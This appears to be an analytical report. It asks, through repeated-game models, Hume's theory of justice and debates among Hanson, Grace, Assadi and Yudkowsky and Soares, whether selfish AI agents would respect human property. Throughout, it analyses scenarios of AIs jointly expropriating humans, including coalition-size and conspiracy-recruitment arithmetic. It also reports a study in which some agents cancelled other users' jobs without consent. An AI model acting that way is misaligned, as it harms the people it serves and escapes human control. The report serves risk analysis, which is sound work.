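# Can cooperative norms among selfish AI agents give grounds for expecting them to protect humans?

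## What is being asked, and what would count as a reason to expect protection?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps, such as running searches, writing code, sending messages and spending money. Agents that work in the same environment compete for resources, but they can also be useful to one another. If they keep meeting, they have reasons to settle on rules such as leaving each other's property alone, keeping bargains and refusing to deal with cheats. They can follow these rules without kindness, just as two merchants can honour a contract without liking each other. If AI agents come to live by such rules, grow far stronger than people and care nothing for them, would the rules that keep one AI from robbing another also keep it from robbing or killing a human?

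Killing humans and robbing them are different outcomes, and an argument may rule out only one. Humans are protected in the weak sense if AIs neither kill them nor take what they need to live. They are protected in the strong sense if they also keep their property. An AI economy that took nearly all the land but left people enough to eat would protect them in the weak sense while expropriating them, which means taking what they own without their consent, by force or by changing the rules.

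Agents already trade and work in large numbers. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, cited a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis showing that payments through one protocol for software agents on Base, a blockchain network, had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Most were for less than 10 cents, and the agents bought things like fresh data or a code security check without asking a person to approve each purchase. OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, according to Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, an essay that calls for a ban on large swarms. The AI Village, a long-running experiment that Kozobarich (2026) followed as an observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, began with four agents working two hours a day and now runs 27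 for eight hours a day. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that interactions between agents will outnumber those involving a person before anybody understands what makes them go well.

Large numbers are weak evidence of a society, though. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) require four properties: each agent has its own objective, common rules bind the agents, the agents themselves decide what to do, and the population is large and keeps interacting. A planner, a coder and a reviewer that together write one program lack the first property, because none of them has any purpose apart from the program. Ten thousand agents working on one mathematical problem would lack it too. Lee and colleagues judge that no existing system has all four.

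Agents that work for different people come closer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each simulated user a separate agent and made the agents draw on one resource, such as a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, roughly four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Commercial products now create the same situation. A blog post about the study (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists a food-delivery tool that lets several people's agents fill one cart, and work channels shared by agents from different companies. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) observes that norms, reputation and law give people reasons for restraint, and agents have nothing comparable yet. So nobody can observe how a settled society of AIs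 treats outsiders, and most of the dispute relies on game theory and on comparisons with animals and human history.

### A repeated game, with numbers

A self-interested agent acts only for its own goals and values others' welfare only as a means to them. The goals can be anything. The standard example in writing on AI risk is a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), Guive Assadi points out that such a machine could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. This kind of indifference differs from malice, and Assadi concedes that there is probably no bargaining with an AI whose goals resemble a serial killer's.

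Suppose two self-interested AIs, A and B, trade once a round. Each can either deliver what it promised (cooperate) or take the other's goods and deliver nothing (cheat). Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the two meet only once, A does better by cheating whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and each gets 1, although both could have had 3. Mutual cheating is an equilibrium, meaning that no single agent gains by changing its behaviour if the others don't change theirs.

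Repeating the game changes these totals by an amount that depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 2.7 now. Suppose each AI cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. With a discount factor of d, steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + ..., or 3/(1 − d). An agent that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). The two are equal when d is one half. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4. Agents that care enough about future payoffs therefore cooperate, even if they have no concern for each other. An agent that expects its operator to shut it down tonight has a discount factor close to zero, regardless of its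 temperament.

A cooperative norm is a rule that members of a group follow because others punish or refuse to cooperate with anyone who breaks it. In a large population, the victim may never meet the cheat again, so the norm often depends on third-party punishment, in which agents the cheat did not harm punish it, for instance by treating a known cheat as acceptable to exploit.

In the version with humans, each AI deals every round with one other AI, on the terms above, and with one human. The AI gets 3 a round if it respects the human's property. If it robs the human, it gets 5 in the first round and 4 in every later one, because the human can resist, but only weakly. If the human's resistance is the only penalty, robbery is the better choice at every discount factor, because it yields more in every round.

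Third-party punishment can reverse this. Under it, the other AIs treat robbing a human as a breach and cheat the robber from then on. An AI that robs its human will also cheat its AI partner in the same round, since every partner will cheat it afterwards anyway. It then gets 10 once and 5 a round afterwards (4 from the human and 1 from trade with partners who now cheat it), while an AI that respects both gets 6 every round. Respecting both is the better choice if the discount factor is at least 0.8. At 0.7, the AIs can sustain honest trade with one another, but this punishment is too weak to protect humans, even if every AI is willing to carry it out.

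Nothing obliges the AIs to stand ready. They could equally settle into robbing humans without objecting to one another's robberies, while still dealing honestly among themselves. Each would then earn 3 from trade and 4 from its human, for a total of 7 a round against 6 under the protective rule. The figures are invented, but they show what a defender of the protective rule has to dispute. Assadi in effect denies that trade would still be worth 3. In his view, robbing humans would undermine confidence in property generally, because each AI would have to wonder whether it was the next target. If that fear reduced the value of trade among AIs from 3 to well below 2, robbing humans would leave the AIs poorer.

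### Possible, likely, lasting

People who argue about this often have different claims in mind. The weakest is that a norm protecting humans is possible among selfish agents. The game has already established this, but the result is easy to get, because the folk theorem in game theory shows that patient agents who meet repeatedly can sustain a very wide range of behaviour as an equilibrium, including silly and cruel patterns.

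Anyone who claims that such a norm is likely needs a reason why AIs would adopt it rather than the others. The usual candidate is a focal point, an arrangement that agents settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Drivers, for example, keep to the left where they expect everyone else to, even if they don't know why the convention exists. Assadi argues along these lines that AIs that enter the human economy gradually will be stuck with a property system inherited from human society.

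The claim that the norm would last as AIs grow stronger is even harder to support. Suppose human resistance fails completely, so that a robbed human yields 5 in every round instead of 4. The punished robber then earns 5 + 1 = 6 a round, the same as an honest AI, and has already taken the 10. The norm therefore fails at any discount factor below 1. A harsher penalty, such as confiscating what the robber took, would restore it, but we would then need a reason to expect AIs to keep raising the penalty for robbing people as people became easier to rob.

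Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares press on this point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and whose human residents are supposed to obey. They argue that this arrangement will obviously end, even though nobody can say when. The analogy assumes that the humans lose nothing by breaking the mice's law, and Assadi disputes that assumption. But he accepts the form of the challenge, since his argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by moving to another focal point.

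### Which reasons count

An AI might leave humans alone because its developers trained it to care about them, or because humans can still compel it by switching it off or cutting its power. It might also do so out of self-interest, because harming humans would lose it trade, ruin its reputation or lead other AIs to punish it. This report examines only this last reason. The first two may also be good reasons for optimism, but whether they hold doesn't depend on the rules AIs keep among themselves.

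Compulsion also works through self-interest, since an AI that protects humans for fear of being shut down is looking after itself. It differs from other self-interested reasons in that humans impose the penalty by force, so the reason disappears once they are too weak to do so. A practical way to sort an argument is to assume that the AI has no regard for humans and that humans have no power to overcome it, then see whether any reason to protect them remains.

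*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) offers a reason that would count. If people expect a superintelligence to steal whatever they make, and they haven't been paid in advance, they will produce too little to be worth stealing. The superintelligence is therefore better off paying them. This argument doesn't require it to care about humans, or humans to be able to overpower it, but it does assume that it wants something they make.

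Assadi makes much the same distinction when he writes that secure property depends neither on affection and shared values nor on a balance of hard power. But he also appeals to shared values elsewhere in the essay, where he doubts that AIs would unite against humanity because most frontier models seem to have values far closer to his own than the average human does. That may well be true, but it is a point about training and doesn't support the claim about selfish agents.

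The word "law-abiding" can describe both robots that value obedience and robots that obey because breaking the law would leave them worse off. Robin Hanson, an economist, argued in a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias that people should want robots that keep a shared law and should worry much less about the robots' values. A reader replied that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values too. That is a good objection to relying on obedience that engineers have to build in, but it does not apply to the second kind of robot, which is the kind at issue here.

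### What the arguments assume

Any argument that rests on rules among AIs needs several AIs of comparable power, because a lone AI that could defeat everyone else would have no other AI to fear or impress. The argument that people stop producing when they expect theft is an exception, since it would apply even to a single superintelligence if it wanted what people make. AIs are hard to count because developers can copy them at will. Yudkowsky and Soares treat all copies that work towards the same end as parts of one AI, so by their measure OpenAI's 10,000 mathematicians are a single agent. A lineage, meaning a family of systems that share weights or a training recipe, might also count as one agent if its members actually shared their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict whether several rival AIs will exist at all.

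The arguments also require agents with persistent goals. The discount factor matters only if an agent has future projects, because otherwise the threat of future exclusion cannot deter it. In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, the legal scholar Peter Salib describes the systems he has in mind as coherently pursuing their own goals over time, and as misaligned to some degree, though not wanting the exact opposite of what humans want. Present agents only partly fit this description. Anthropic finds that they work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, with clear inputs and outputs, but stumble when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with separate goals. Grigera Naón reports that around 90 per cent of qualifying active wallets on Base received new funds within 30 days, which suggests continuing tasks. But those tasks belong to the developers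 who fund the wallets, so they are little evidence of goals that an agent would pursue for itself.

The final assumption is that humans are much weaker than the AIs combined. Otherwise, humans could force the AIs to protect them, and nobody would need to ask about norms. Hanson distinguishes an earlier period, when robots are not vastly more capable than people and the two make productive partners, from a later one, when people have few skills left to offer. Expecting protection is harder to justify in the later period.

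### The main disputants

Hanson hopes that in that later period robots will keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because people and ants cannot talk to each other. Assadi takes this as a sign that a gap in ability need not prevent bargains between AIs and humans. He contributes the argument from precedent, which is that AIs that took property from humans would have reason to fear for their own. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would give AIs rights to own property and make contracts so that both sides gain more from trade than from conflict. Assadi notes that their case assumes AIs will want to buy human labour.

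Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is warier of cooperation itself. *Cooperation*, a section of his textbook, warns that competition between groups may lead AIs to favour other AIs over humans, and that AIs may come to prefer one another as partners because humans take so long to return a favour. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and deny that order among AIs would protect humans. They argue that two AIs can agree to leave each other's things alone without deciding that anything belongs to a human.

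## Do the rules that sustain cooperation settle who is protected?

Yudkowsky and Soares's objection would fail if AIs could keep the peace among themselves only by keeping it with humans too. Game theorists have worked out which patterns of behaviour selfish agents can sustain when they meet repeatedly, and their results can be used to check whether peace among AIs requires peace with humans. The central result is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves it for agents who discount the future and carry out a threat only if doing so is in their interest.

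### What the folk theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns a game that the same players repeat forever. Each player has a minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma between the AIs A and B, this is 1, because an AI that always cheats gets at least 1 a round whatever the other does. A set of average payoffs is feasible if the players could produce it by some mixture of their possible moves. If the players discount the future little enough, then for any feasible set that gives every player more than its minimax payoff, the repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs.

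The simplest version of the proof extends the threat that A and B made in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Everyone follows the chosen pattern until a player departs from it, and then the others hold that player to its minimax payoff permanently.

The pattern can be very unequal. Suppose A cheats every second round while B always cooperates, and both know that if either departs from this pattern, they will both cheat forever. A's payoffs then alternate between 5 and 3, and B's between 0 and 3. B still does better to keep cooperating. With a discount factor of 0.9, B's payoffs from the start of a round in which A will cheat are worth about 14.2, while cheating in that round would give B 1 a round from then on, which is worth 10. If B instead cheated in a round in which A cooperates, its payoffs would be worth 14, compared with about 15.8 if it kept cooperating.

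The theorem guarantees a player only its minimax payoff, since no equilibrium can push it lower. For a human among much stronger AIs, this is whatever the human could keep if every AI set out to ruin them. People who can hide or burn the crops have a slightly higher minimum than people who can't. Above that minimum, the theorem allows equilibria in which humans keep anything from almost none of their property to all of it. It also assumes that the same players return each round. Killing a human removes a player from the game, so the theorem no longer guarantees that person even the minimax payoff.

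### Punishment can enforce almost anything

The short proof has a gap. Keeping a cheat's payoff low forever may also hurt the punishers, and selfish agents will stop punishing if they prefer to. This isn't a problem for A and B, who threaten each other with mutual cheating. That is already an equilibrium of a single round, so neither needs a further reason to carry out the threat. Harsher punishments do need a further reason, and in Fudenberg and Maskin's analysis, it is that anyone who fails to punish must expect to be punished, as must anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on without end.

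Discounting can break this chain. In one of their examples, a punisher loses 2 a round while the cheat merely gets 0. The punisher will go through with it only if the other player threatens a longer punishment, and that threat needs a still longer one behind it. Because rounds in the distant future count for little, eventually no punishment is long enough. Fudenberg and Maskin repair the theorem in two ways. With two players, both hold each other's payoffs down for a fixed number of rounds, starting the count again if either departs, and then return to the old pattern. With more players, those who did their share of the punishing get slightly higher payoffs afterwards.

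Punishers can get better terms only if one player's payoff can rise without everyone else's rising equally. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players always receive the same payoff and the general theorem fails. AIs that all wanted exactly the same outcome would be in that position, since none could punish another without punishing itself.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study the evolution of human culture, found something similar in populations where agents don't calculate and successful strategies simply spread. Part of their result is discouraging for cooperation of any kind. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) report it, punishing may become more common at first if punishers gain more than they lose by it, but it can't get beyond a modest frequency, because punishers benefit everybody, including agents that cooperate but avoid those losses by leaving the punishing to others.

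*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) analyses a strategy that punishes both offenders and those who fail to punish them. If the penalties are heavy enough, a population that follows this strategy is stable. But the strategy can stabilise any behaviour that is costly to the individual, whether or not the group gains from it.

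How well AIs enforce rules among themselves is therefore no evidence of whether those rules would protect humans. An AI society might have excellent courts, accurate reputations and severe penalties for breach of contract, yet not treat robbing a human as an offence.

### A norm that survives one deviator but not a joint switch

Suppose cooperation with other AIs is worth v = 10 to each AI in every period, and the discount factor d is 0.9. Taking from humans adds g = 4 per period, and humans can do nothing about it. Other AIs can't stop an AI from taking either, but under a protective norm they refuse ever to cooperate again with one that does.

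With a discount factor of d = 0.9, an AI that abides by the norm gets v = 10 a period, which is worth v/(1 − d) = 100. An AI that takes gets v + g = 14 in the first period, before the others react, and g = 4 in every period after that, which is worth v + g/(1 − d) = 50. Abiding is at least as good whenever d·v ≥ g. Here d·v is 9 and g is 4, so the norm holds, and it would hold for any discount factor down to 0.4.

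Now suppose that every AI takes from humans and none of them objects. Each gets 14 a period, worth 140. This is also an equilibrium, because an AI that left humans alone would lose 4 a period and gain nothing in return.

| Pattern | Worth to an AI |
|---|---|
| All take from humans, and none cooperate with one another | 40 |
| One takes, and the others shut it out | 50 (to the taker) |
| All leave humans alone and cooperate | 100 |
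| All take from humans and cooperate | 140 |

The protective norm deters any single AI from taking from humans, yet every AI would be better off if they all dropped the norm together. The norm is also an equilibrium only if AIs are patient and punish those that break it, whereas the equilibrium in which all AIs take from humans requires no patience in how they treat humans and no punishment of AIs that spare them.

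A joint switch can include only some of the AIs. Suppose a share s of them start taking at the same time and go on cooperating with one another, while the rest shut them out. If the value of cooperation is proportional to the number of partners, each member of the breakaway group gets 14 at first and then 10s + 4 a period. At a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to 50 + 90s, which is more than 100 once s exceeds five ninths, or about 56 per cent. A group larger than that would gain by breaking away, and the AIs left behind would then have good reason to join it.

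Still, agents often fail to make a change that would benefit them all. Suppose a pointless rule requires each AI to destroy 8 of the 10 units it earns each period, and the others shut out any AI that refuses. Obeying is worth 20, while refusing is worth 10 if the outcast has no humans to rob. So the AIs go on destroying their earnings, although without the rule each would have 100. If AIs could get stuck with a custom like that, they could also get stuck with one that protects humans, which would require them to give up much less. A defender of the protective norm can reasonably rely on this inertia. But the defence then depends on AIs being bad at changing their rules together, which is strange to count on in agents that are supposed to be far more capable than people.

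The figure of 140 also depends on the assumption, contrary to Assadi, that taking from humans leaves cooperation among AIs as valuable as before. The switch would not be worthwhile if the value of cooperation fell below 6.

Selfish AIs also need a reason to punish. Suppose there are 101 AIs, so that each has 100 partners, and each partner is worth 0.1 a period. An AI that refuses to deal with a known taker loses 0.1. A selfish agent won't accept even that small loss for nothing, and the human victim can't compensate it. But if the others also shut out anyone who deals with a taker, an AI that carries on dealing stands to lose nearly all of its 10 to save 0.1, so it will punish the taker. The same arithmetic would hold if the offence were returning stolen goods to a human.

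Uncertainty about other AIs might give a selfish AI a reason to protect humans. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that another AI was built to shun anyone who harms a human, even against its own interest, it might avoid harming humans to stay on good terms with that AI. Other selfish AIs might also benefit from being mistaken for an AI of this kind. Fudenberg and Maskin studied this mechanism in games with a fixed last round. If the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have no such doubts about each other, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. A small chance that the other player is "crazy", meaning that it follows some pattern regardless of its interest, can sustain cooperation for most of a long game.

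But the outcome depends on what kind of craziness the players suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, in two-player games, the right crazy type can approximately support any outcome the folk theorem allows, however unlikely that type is. A 1 per cent chance of meeting an AI that shuns friends of humans would push selfish agents away from protecting humans. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which unusual AIs exist, which depends on how developers train them.

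### Hume's weaker creatures

Philosophers have had much the same dispute about people. On the view that justice is mutual advantage, its rules are the ones that self-interested people would accept because each gains when everyone complies. Philosophers usually trace this view to David Hume. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the rules of justice are that people keep what they possess, transfer it only by consent and do what they promise. Self-interested people could arrive at these rules gradually, without a formal agreement, as they learned how inconvenient it was to break them. AIs that wanted to trade with one another would need similar rules.

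Hume later imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they were "incapable of all resistance" and could never make humans "feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat the creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain people at all and the creatures could own nothing.

Hume was uneasy about what this implied. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, points to the lines that follow, where Hume observes that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in this position towards the native peoples of the Americas, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Hume evidently thought they had acted unjustly, but he didn't explain how his theory could support that verdict. The obvious explanation is that the Europeans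 were wrong about the facts, because the native peoples could resist and resent their treatment. But that explanation wouldn't extend justice to creatures who really were helpless.

Sugden defends Hume by pointing out that Hume never meant justice to be the whole of morality. Hume held that a father is bound to care for his children and a rich man to give to people in need, and he traced both obligations to natural feeling. So the weaker creatures in Hume's world do have some protection, but it comes entirely from sympathy, which a self-interested AI lacks by definition. If Hume was right about justice, humans who could neither resist such AIs nor make them feel the effects of human resentment would have no protection.

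Later writers in this tradition accepted the same limit. David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* derives moral constraints from rational bargaining, wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". John Rawls, whose theory also starts from cooperation, set aside the case of people whose permanent disabilities keep them from cooperating in the usual sense. Critics regard this as a fatal defect and call it the Vulnerability Objection. They argue that if justice requires anything, it requires that people don't starve because they are ill or disabled, so a theory on which such people are owed nothing must be wrong.

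Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable*, distinguishes two ways of being vulnerable in this sense. Some people can't add to what others produce, or add less than they need to live on. Others can't harm or inconvenience anyone, so nobody gains by making peace with them. Humans could be vulnerable in both ways in Hanson's later period, when robots greatly outclass people.

For a philosopher, the injustice of leaving the vulnerable out is a reason to reject the theory. But the claim that selfish agents would leave them out can also be read as a prediction, and the injustice of an outcome doesn't show that it won't happen. For humans living among AIs, the important question is whether the prediction is correct.

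### Selfish contributors who support the helpless

Peter Vanderschraaf denies that selfish agents have to exclude anyone. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that critics of justice as mutual advantage have read into the theory a Contribution Requirement, a rule that only those who contribute may share in the benefits. He says a system of mutual advantage has to penalise people who could contribute and refuse, but not people who can't contribute. He supports this with the Provider-Recipient game, which he developed further in his 2019 book *Strategic Justice*. Eriksson explains how the game works.

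Members of a community meet in pairs, with a new partner each round and no known last round. Chance decides their roles. One is the provider, who produces a good, and the other is a recipient, who is either active or inactive. A provider who meets an active recipient has to offer a share, and the recipient can accept it or destroy the whole good. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider may keep everything.

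Under the members' rule, a provider offers half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. A member becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half. An active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and rejects even a generous offer from a guilty one.

If a provider meets an inactive recipient and keeps the whole good, the recipient can't retaliate, but the provider becomes guilty. In later rounds it receives nothing when it is a recipient, and active recipients destroy what it produces. If the provider values the future enough, it does better by sharing. A member who is inactive for life never has the chance to make a mean offer, so it stays innocent and receives half from every selfish provider, even though it can never give them anything or hurt them.

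They may be content with this because most of them are sometimes inactive. Vanderschraaf considers a member who, whenever it is a provider, meets an inactive recipient. Even this unlucky member does better under a rule of sharing equally with everyone than under a rule of sharing only with active recipients, if it is inactive more than 29.29 per cent of the time. Made-up figures can illustrate how such a threshold arises. Suppose the whole good is worth 10 to whoever has it, and half is worth 7 because the first half meets the more urgent needs. When a provider shares with an inactive recipient, the provider loses 3 and the recipient gains 7. An agent that is inactive for a fraction p of the rounds and a provider in the rest gains on balance if 7p is more than 3(1 − p), that is, if p is above 0.3.

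The game shows that selfish agents could sustain support for the helpless. In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt (2022) distinguishes the objection that such protection is impossible from the objections that it isn't guaranteed and that it is improbable. A single model in which the vulnerable do well is enough to answer the first. Van Schoelandt concedes that nobody can guarantee protection, and leaves the question of its probability to further research.

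Von Platz (2022), in *The silver bullet*, similarly objects that the game establishes concern for the vulnerable in some situations, while answering the objection requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations. This gap matters less for forecasting what AIs will do, because humans need a rule that protects the weak in the society they actually face, not in every conceivable one. But the game doesn't assure that they will get such a rule.

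Eriksson explains why they might not. The contributors gain from supporting people who are temporarily inactive, because each of them will be inactive at some point. They would gain even more from a rule that excludes anyone who is inactive for life, because fewer people would share the same amount of the good. The punishments in Vanderschraaf's game give each contributor a reason to follow the inclusive rule once it exists, but they give the contributors as a group no reason to adopt it, or to keep it when a rule that requires less of them is available. This is the gap between 100 and 140 in the example with AIs.

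Sugden comes to a similar conclusion with a game based on the collections some British workers took for sick workmates before the welfare state. In each period one worker is sick, and the others contribute if that worker is in good standing. Workers lose their good standing by failing to pay. Sugden then adds a few members who fall sick like everyone else but can never pay, and who always count as being in good standing. If there aren't too many of them, the practice is still stable, and everyone who pays is better off than with no collections. But Sugden denies that the arrangement between payers and non-payers is mutually advantageous. Two farmers might come to help each other with the harvest without ever discussing it, but no such understanding would develop between someone who can give help and someone who never can.

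The disagreement is partly about what to compare the rule with. In the example with AIs, the protective norm is worth 100 to each AI. That is more than the 40 each gets without any cooperation, but 40 less than each would get from cooperation that leaves humans out. Vanderschraaf's defence relies on the first comparison, whereas agents who can choose among rules will make the second.

Sugden does suggest how a community might come to include people who can't contribute. It is a small mental step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". He also thinks members would find it inhumane to refuse a workmate who couldn't contribute through no fault of their own. Selfish AIs would not be moved by concern about inhumanity. The small mental step is more promising, because AIs might extend a rule too far out of habit, or because nobody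 bothered to write in an exception. But a selfish agent that noticed the mistake and could get others to notice it would gain by correcting it.

### Are humans like the vulnerable members?

Vanderschraaf's contributors have a reason to look after inactive members because they expect to be inactive themselves. AIs can become helpless too. An AI may run out of money for computing power, its operator may pause it, or newer systems may outclass it so thoroughly that it has nothing left to sell. Selfish AIs could well want insurance against this. But a helpless AI does not become a human, so insurance that covers only AIs would protect it just as well and, using the figures above, would save 3 every time the helpless party was a human. An AI would want the wider rule only if it suspected that the others might later exclude it as well as humans.

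The contributors must also be able to tell who is permanently inactive. Eriksson thinks that people's readiness to share with the vulnerable may have evolved partly because tracking who was permanently disabled and who was only ill wasn't worth the effort. If so, the permanently disabled benefited from being hard to distinguish from people who would soon be useful again. Humans among AIs would have less of this protection. Someone who traded only through software agents might pass for an AI for a while, but probably not once other AIs had a reason to find out who owned the account.

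Unlike Vanderschraaf's inactive members, who produce nothing and live on what others give them, humans who kept their farms, power stations and factories could support themselves and would need AIs only to leave them alone. Eriksson discusses a proposal to count leaving others in peace as a contribution, and objects that it does little for people who can't work and need actual resources. That objection is weaker for a species with its own economy. But if AIs could use the land and the power stations, leaving humans alone would mean giving up whatever those would have yielded, which is the 4 a period in the earlier example. And if humans are no threat, AIs gain nothing from a human promise to leave them in peace.

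Vanderschraaf worries that his theory may include too many beings. He argues that without a Contribution Requirement, a society of mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. In his later work, he nevertheless expects human communities to limit membership to humans, because that is the boundary everyone notices. By the same reasoning, AIs might limit membership to AIs. Eriksson has not become more hopeful about the vulnerable. Eriksson (2024) reviews a series of replies to the objection and finds that none solves the problem.

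### What a player who adds nothing is due

Cooperative game theory studies how groups might divide what they produce together. Lloyd Shapley published a standard formula for crediting each member in 1953. If the players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds to what the group can produce, averaged over every possible order of joining. A player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.

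Suppose two AIs can produce 20 together and nothing separately, and a human adds nothing to what either or both can produce. The three can join in six orders, and the human's arrival adds nothing in any of them, so the human gets 0 and the AIs get 10 each.

This is weaker evidence about what AIs would do than it may appear. The formula divides a total in proportion to what members add, and Shapley required from the start that players who add nothing receive nothing. Selfish agents don't have to follow that formula. They might give a share to a player who adds nothing because a norm requires it, as in Vanderschraaf's game, or seize the share of a player who contributes.

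The human's value also depends on whether the AIs need consent to use the human's property. The human might, for example, have land that would raise the total from 20 to 24 if all three worked together. If the AIs need consent to use it, the human adds 4 in the two of six orders in which the human joins last. The human's Shapley value is then 8/6, or about 1.33, and each AI gets about 11.33. If the AIs can use the land without consent, they produce 24 on their own, so each gets 12 and the human is back to zero. The only difference is that the AIs in the first case already respect the human's property, which the norm was supposed to explain. Vanderschraaf criticised Gauthier on similar grounds, in a passage that Eriksson quotes. Gauthier's bargainers respect property before they have agreed on anything, but Vanderschraaf replied that property rights are among the gains from cooperation, so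 a theorist who relies only on mutual advantage can't assume them from the start.

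## Would AIs live under one law with humans, or keep a law for themselves?

Hanson avoids this difficulty by starting from a law that already covers humans. People own land, houses and shares today, and their property rights will already be in force when AIs enter the economy. Selfish agents would only have to respect these existing rights, as they respect one another's, rather than create new ones for humans.

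Hanson's 2009 post asks readers to imagine that they must leave their country and choose another. Most would want a country that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. Few would look for one whose people were short, stupid and sickly, or study how its citizens answered surveys about values. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about whether their skills were valued, but just as much about prices and safety. Hanson thinks humanity will be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable than people. Retirees need their neighbours to treat them according to the law the neighbours keep among themselves, but they don't need to be loved or to make anything the neighbours want. He expects such robots to be so rich that humanity's savings would buy a comfortable place among them, though not a central one.

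The argument gets stronger if the AIs' wealth outgrows what humans own. In the earlier example, human property was worth 4 a period to each AI, so jointly robbing humans was profitable unless it cut the value of trade from 10 to below 6. If the property were worth only 0.04, robbery would become unprofitable once trade fell below 9.96, a drop of less than half a per cent. Early on, though, humans own nearly everything that AIs could use, so the temptation is much larger.

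Hanson himself lists circumstances in which newcomers' values matter. There might be enough immigrants to vote down the law that makes a country worth living in, or they might be unhappy enough to revolt. Robots in the later period could do either. Retirees also have an advantage humanity would lack. The citizens around them expect to grow old, so they want the law to protect the savings of people who no longer work. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why robots that could change the law would keep it.

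### A majority that sides with the victim

Grace at first found Hanson's claim unlikely. She expected laws to protect people from AIs of roughly human ability, but not from much stronger ones. She partly changed her mind after considering what law does. In a group where nobody is stronger than all the rest combined, the strongest coalition takes what it wants if there is no law, and the conflict leaves the group as a whole worse off. Law ends this because a very large group commits in advance to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone strong enough to rob a neighbour then faces a much stronger majority.

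Grace uses "law" to mean this commitment, whatever the statutes say. If politicians legalised theft from one ethnic group, she would count that as breaking the law, because they would be trying to lead part of the majority into a new coalition. Real cases are less clear. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises a post that expects private property to survive on the scale of galaxies but also calls for aggressive taxes on wealth. He treats such taxes as the benign way of not respecting private property. An AI majority could tax away most of what humans own without repealing any law against theft. Grace's definition would count that as a breach too, but the definition would help humans only if the AIs agreed.

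The commitment is hard to abandon. An AI that wants to rob humans safely needs a majority to change sides with it, and it must approach possible allies before they have agreed to join. Each AI it approaches can report it, and risks punishment for keeping quiet. A larger plot is more likely to be noticed, and the other AIs will want to punish it more severely. Among the 101 AIs of the earlier example, a breakaway group needs 57 members to do better than it would under the protective norm, so the first conspirator must recruit 56. If each AI it approaches has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the conspirator has about a 6 per cent chance of recruiting them all undetected. If three AIs were powerful enough to carry out the plan, the conspirator would need only two recruits and would have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding detection.

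On Grace's view, the number of powerful agents matters more than how far they outclass humans. Three AIs that together matched the power of the rest of the world would be dangerous to everyone. Millions of similarly powerful AIs could keep the law stable much as people do now, even if the humans among them were powerless, but this assumes that each AI decides separately. If all the copies in a lineage acted together, a million AIs from three lineages might act like three conspirators.

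Grace also thinks that AIs that robbed one minority would have reason to fear being in the next minority to be robbed. Neither this fear nor the difficulty of plotting depends on human nature, but other things that keep human law stable might. People may leave the weak alone out of compassion, so the safety of the elderly and the left-handed is poor evidence that the law protects them. Groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, some foreigners and hated minorities, make a better test. Grace believes these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but says she hasn't looked into it extensively. Conformity could make law more or less stable, since it keeps people loyal to the existing majority but would push them to join a new one once enough others had.

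### An agreement between AIs

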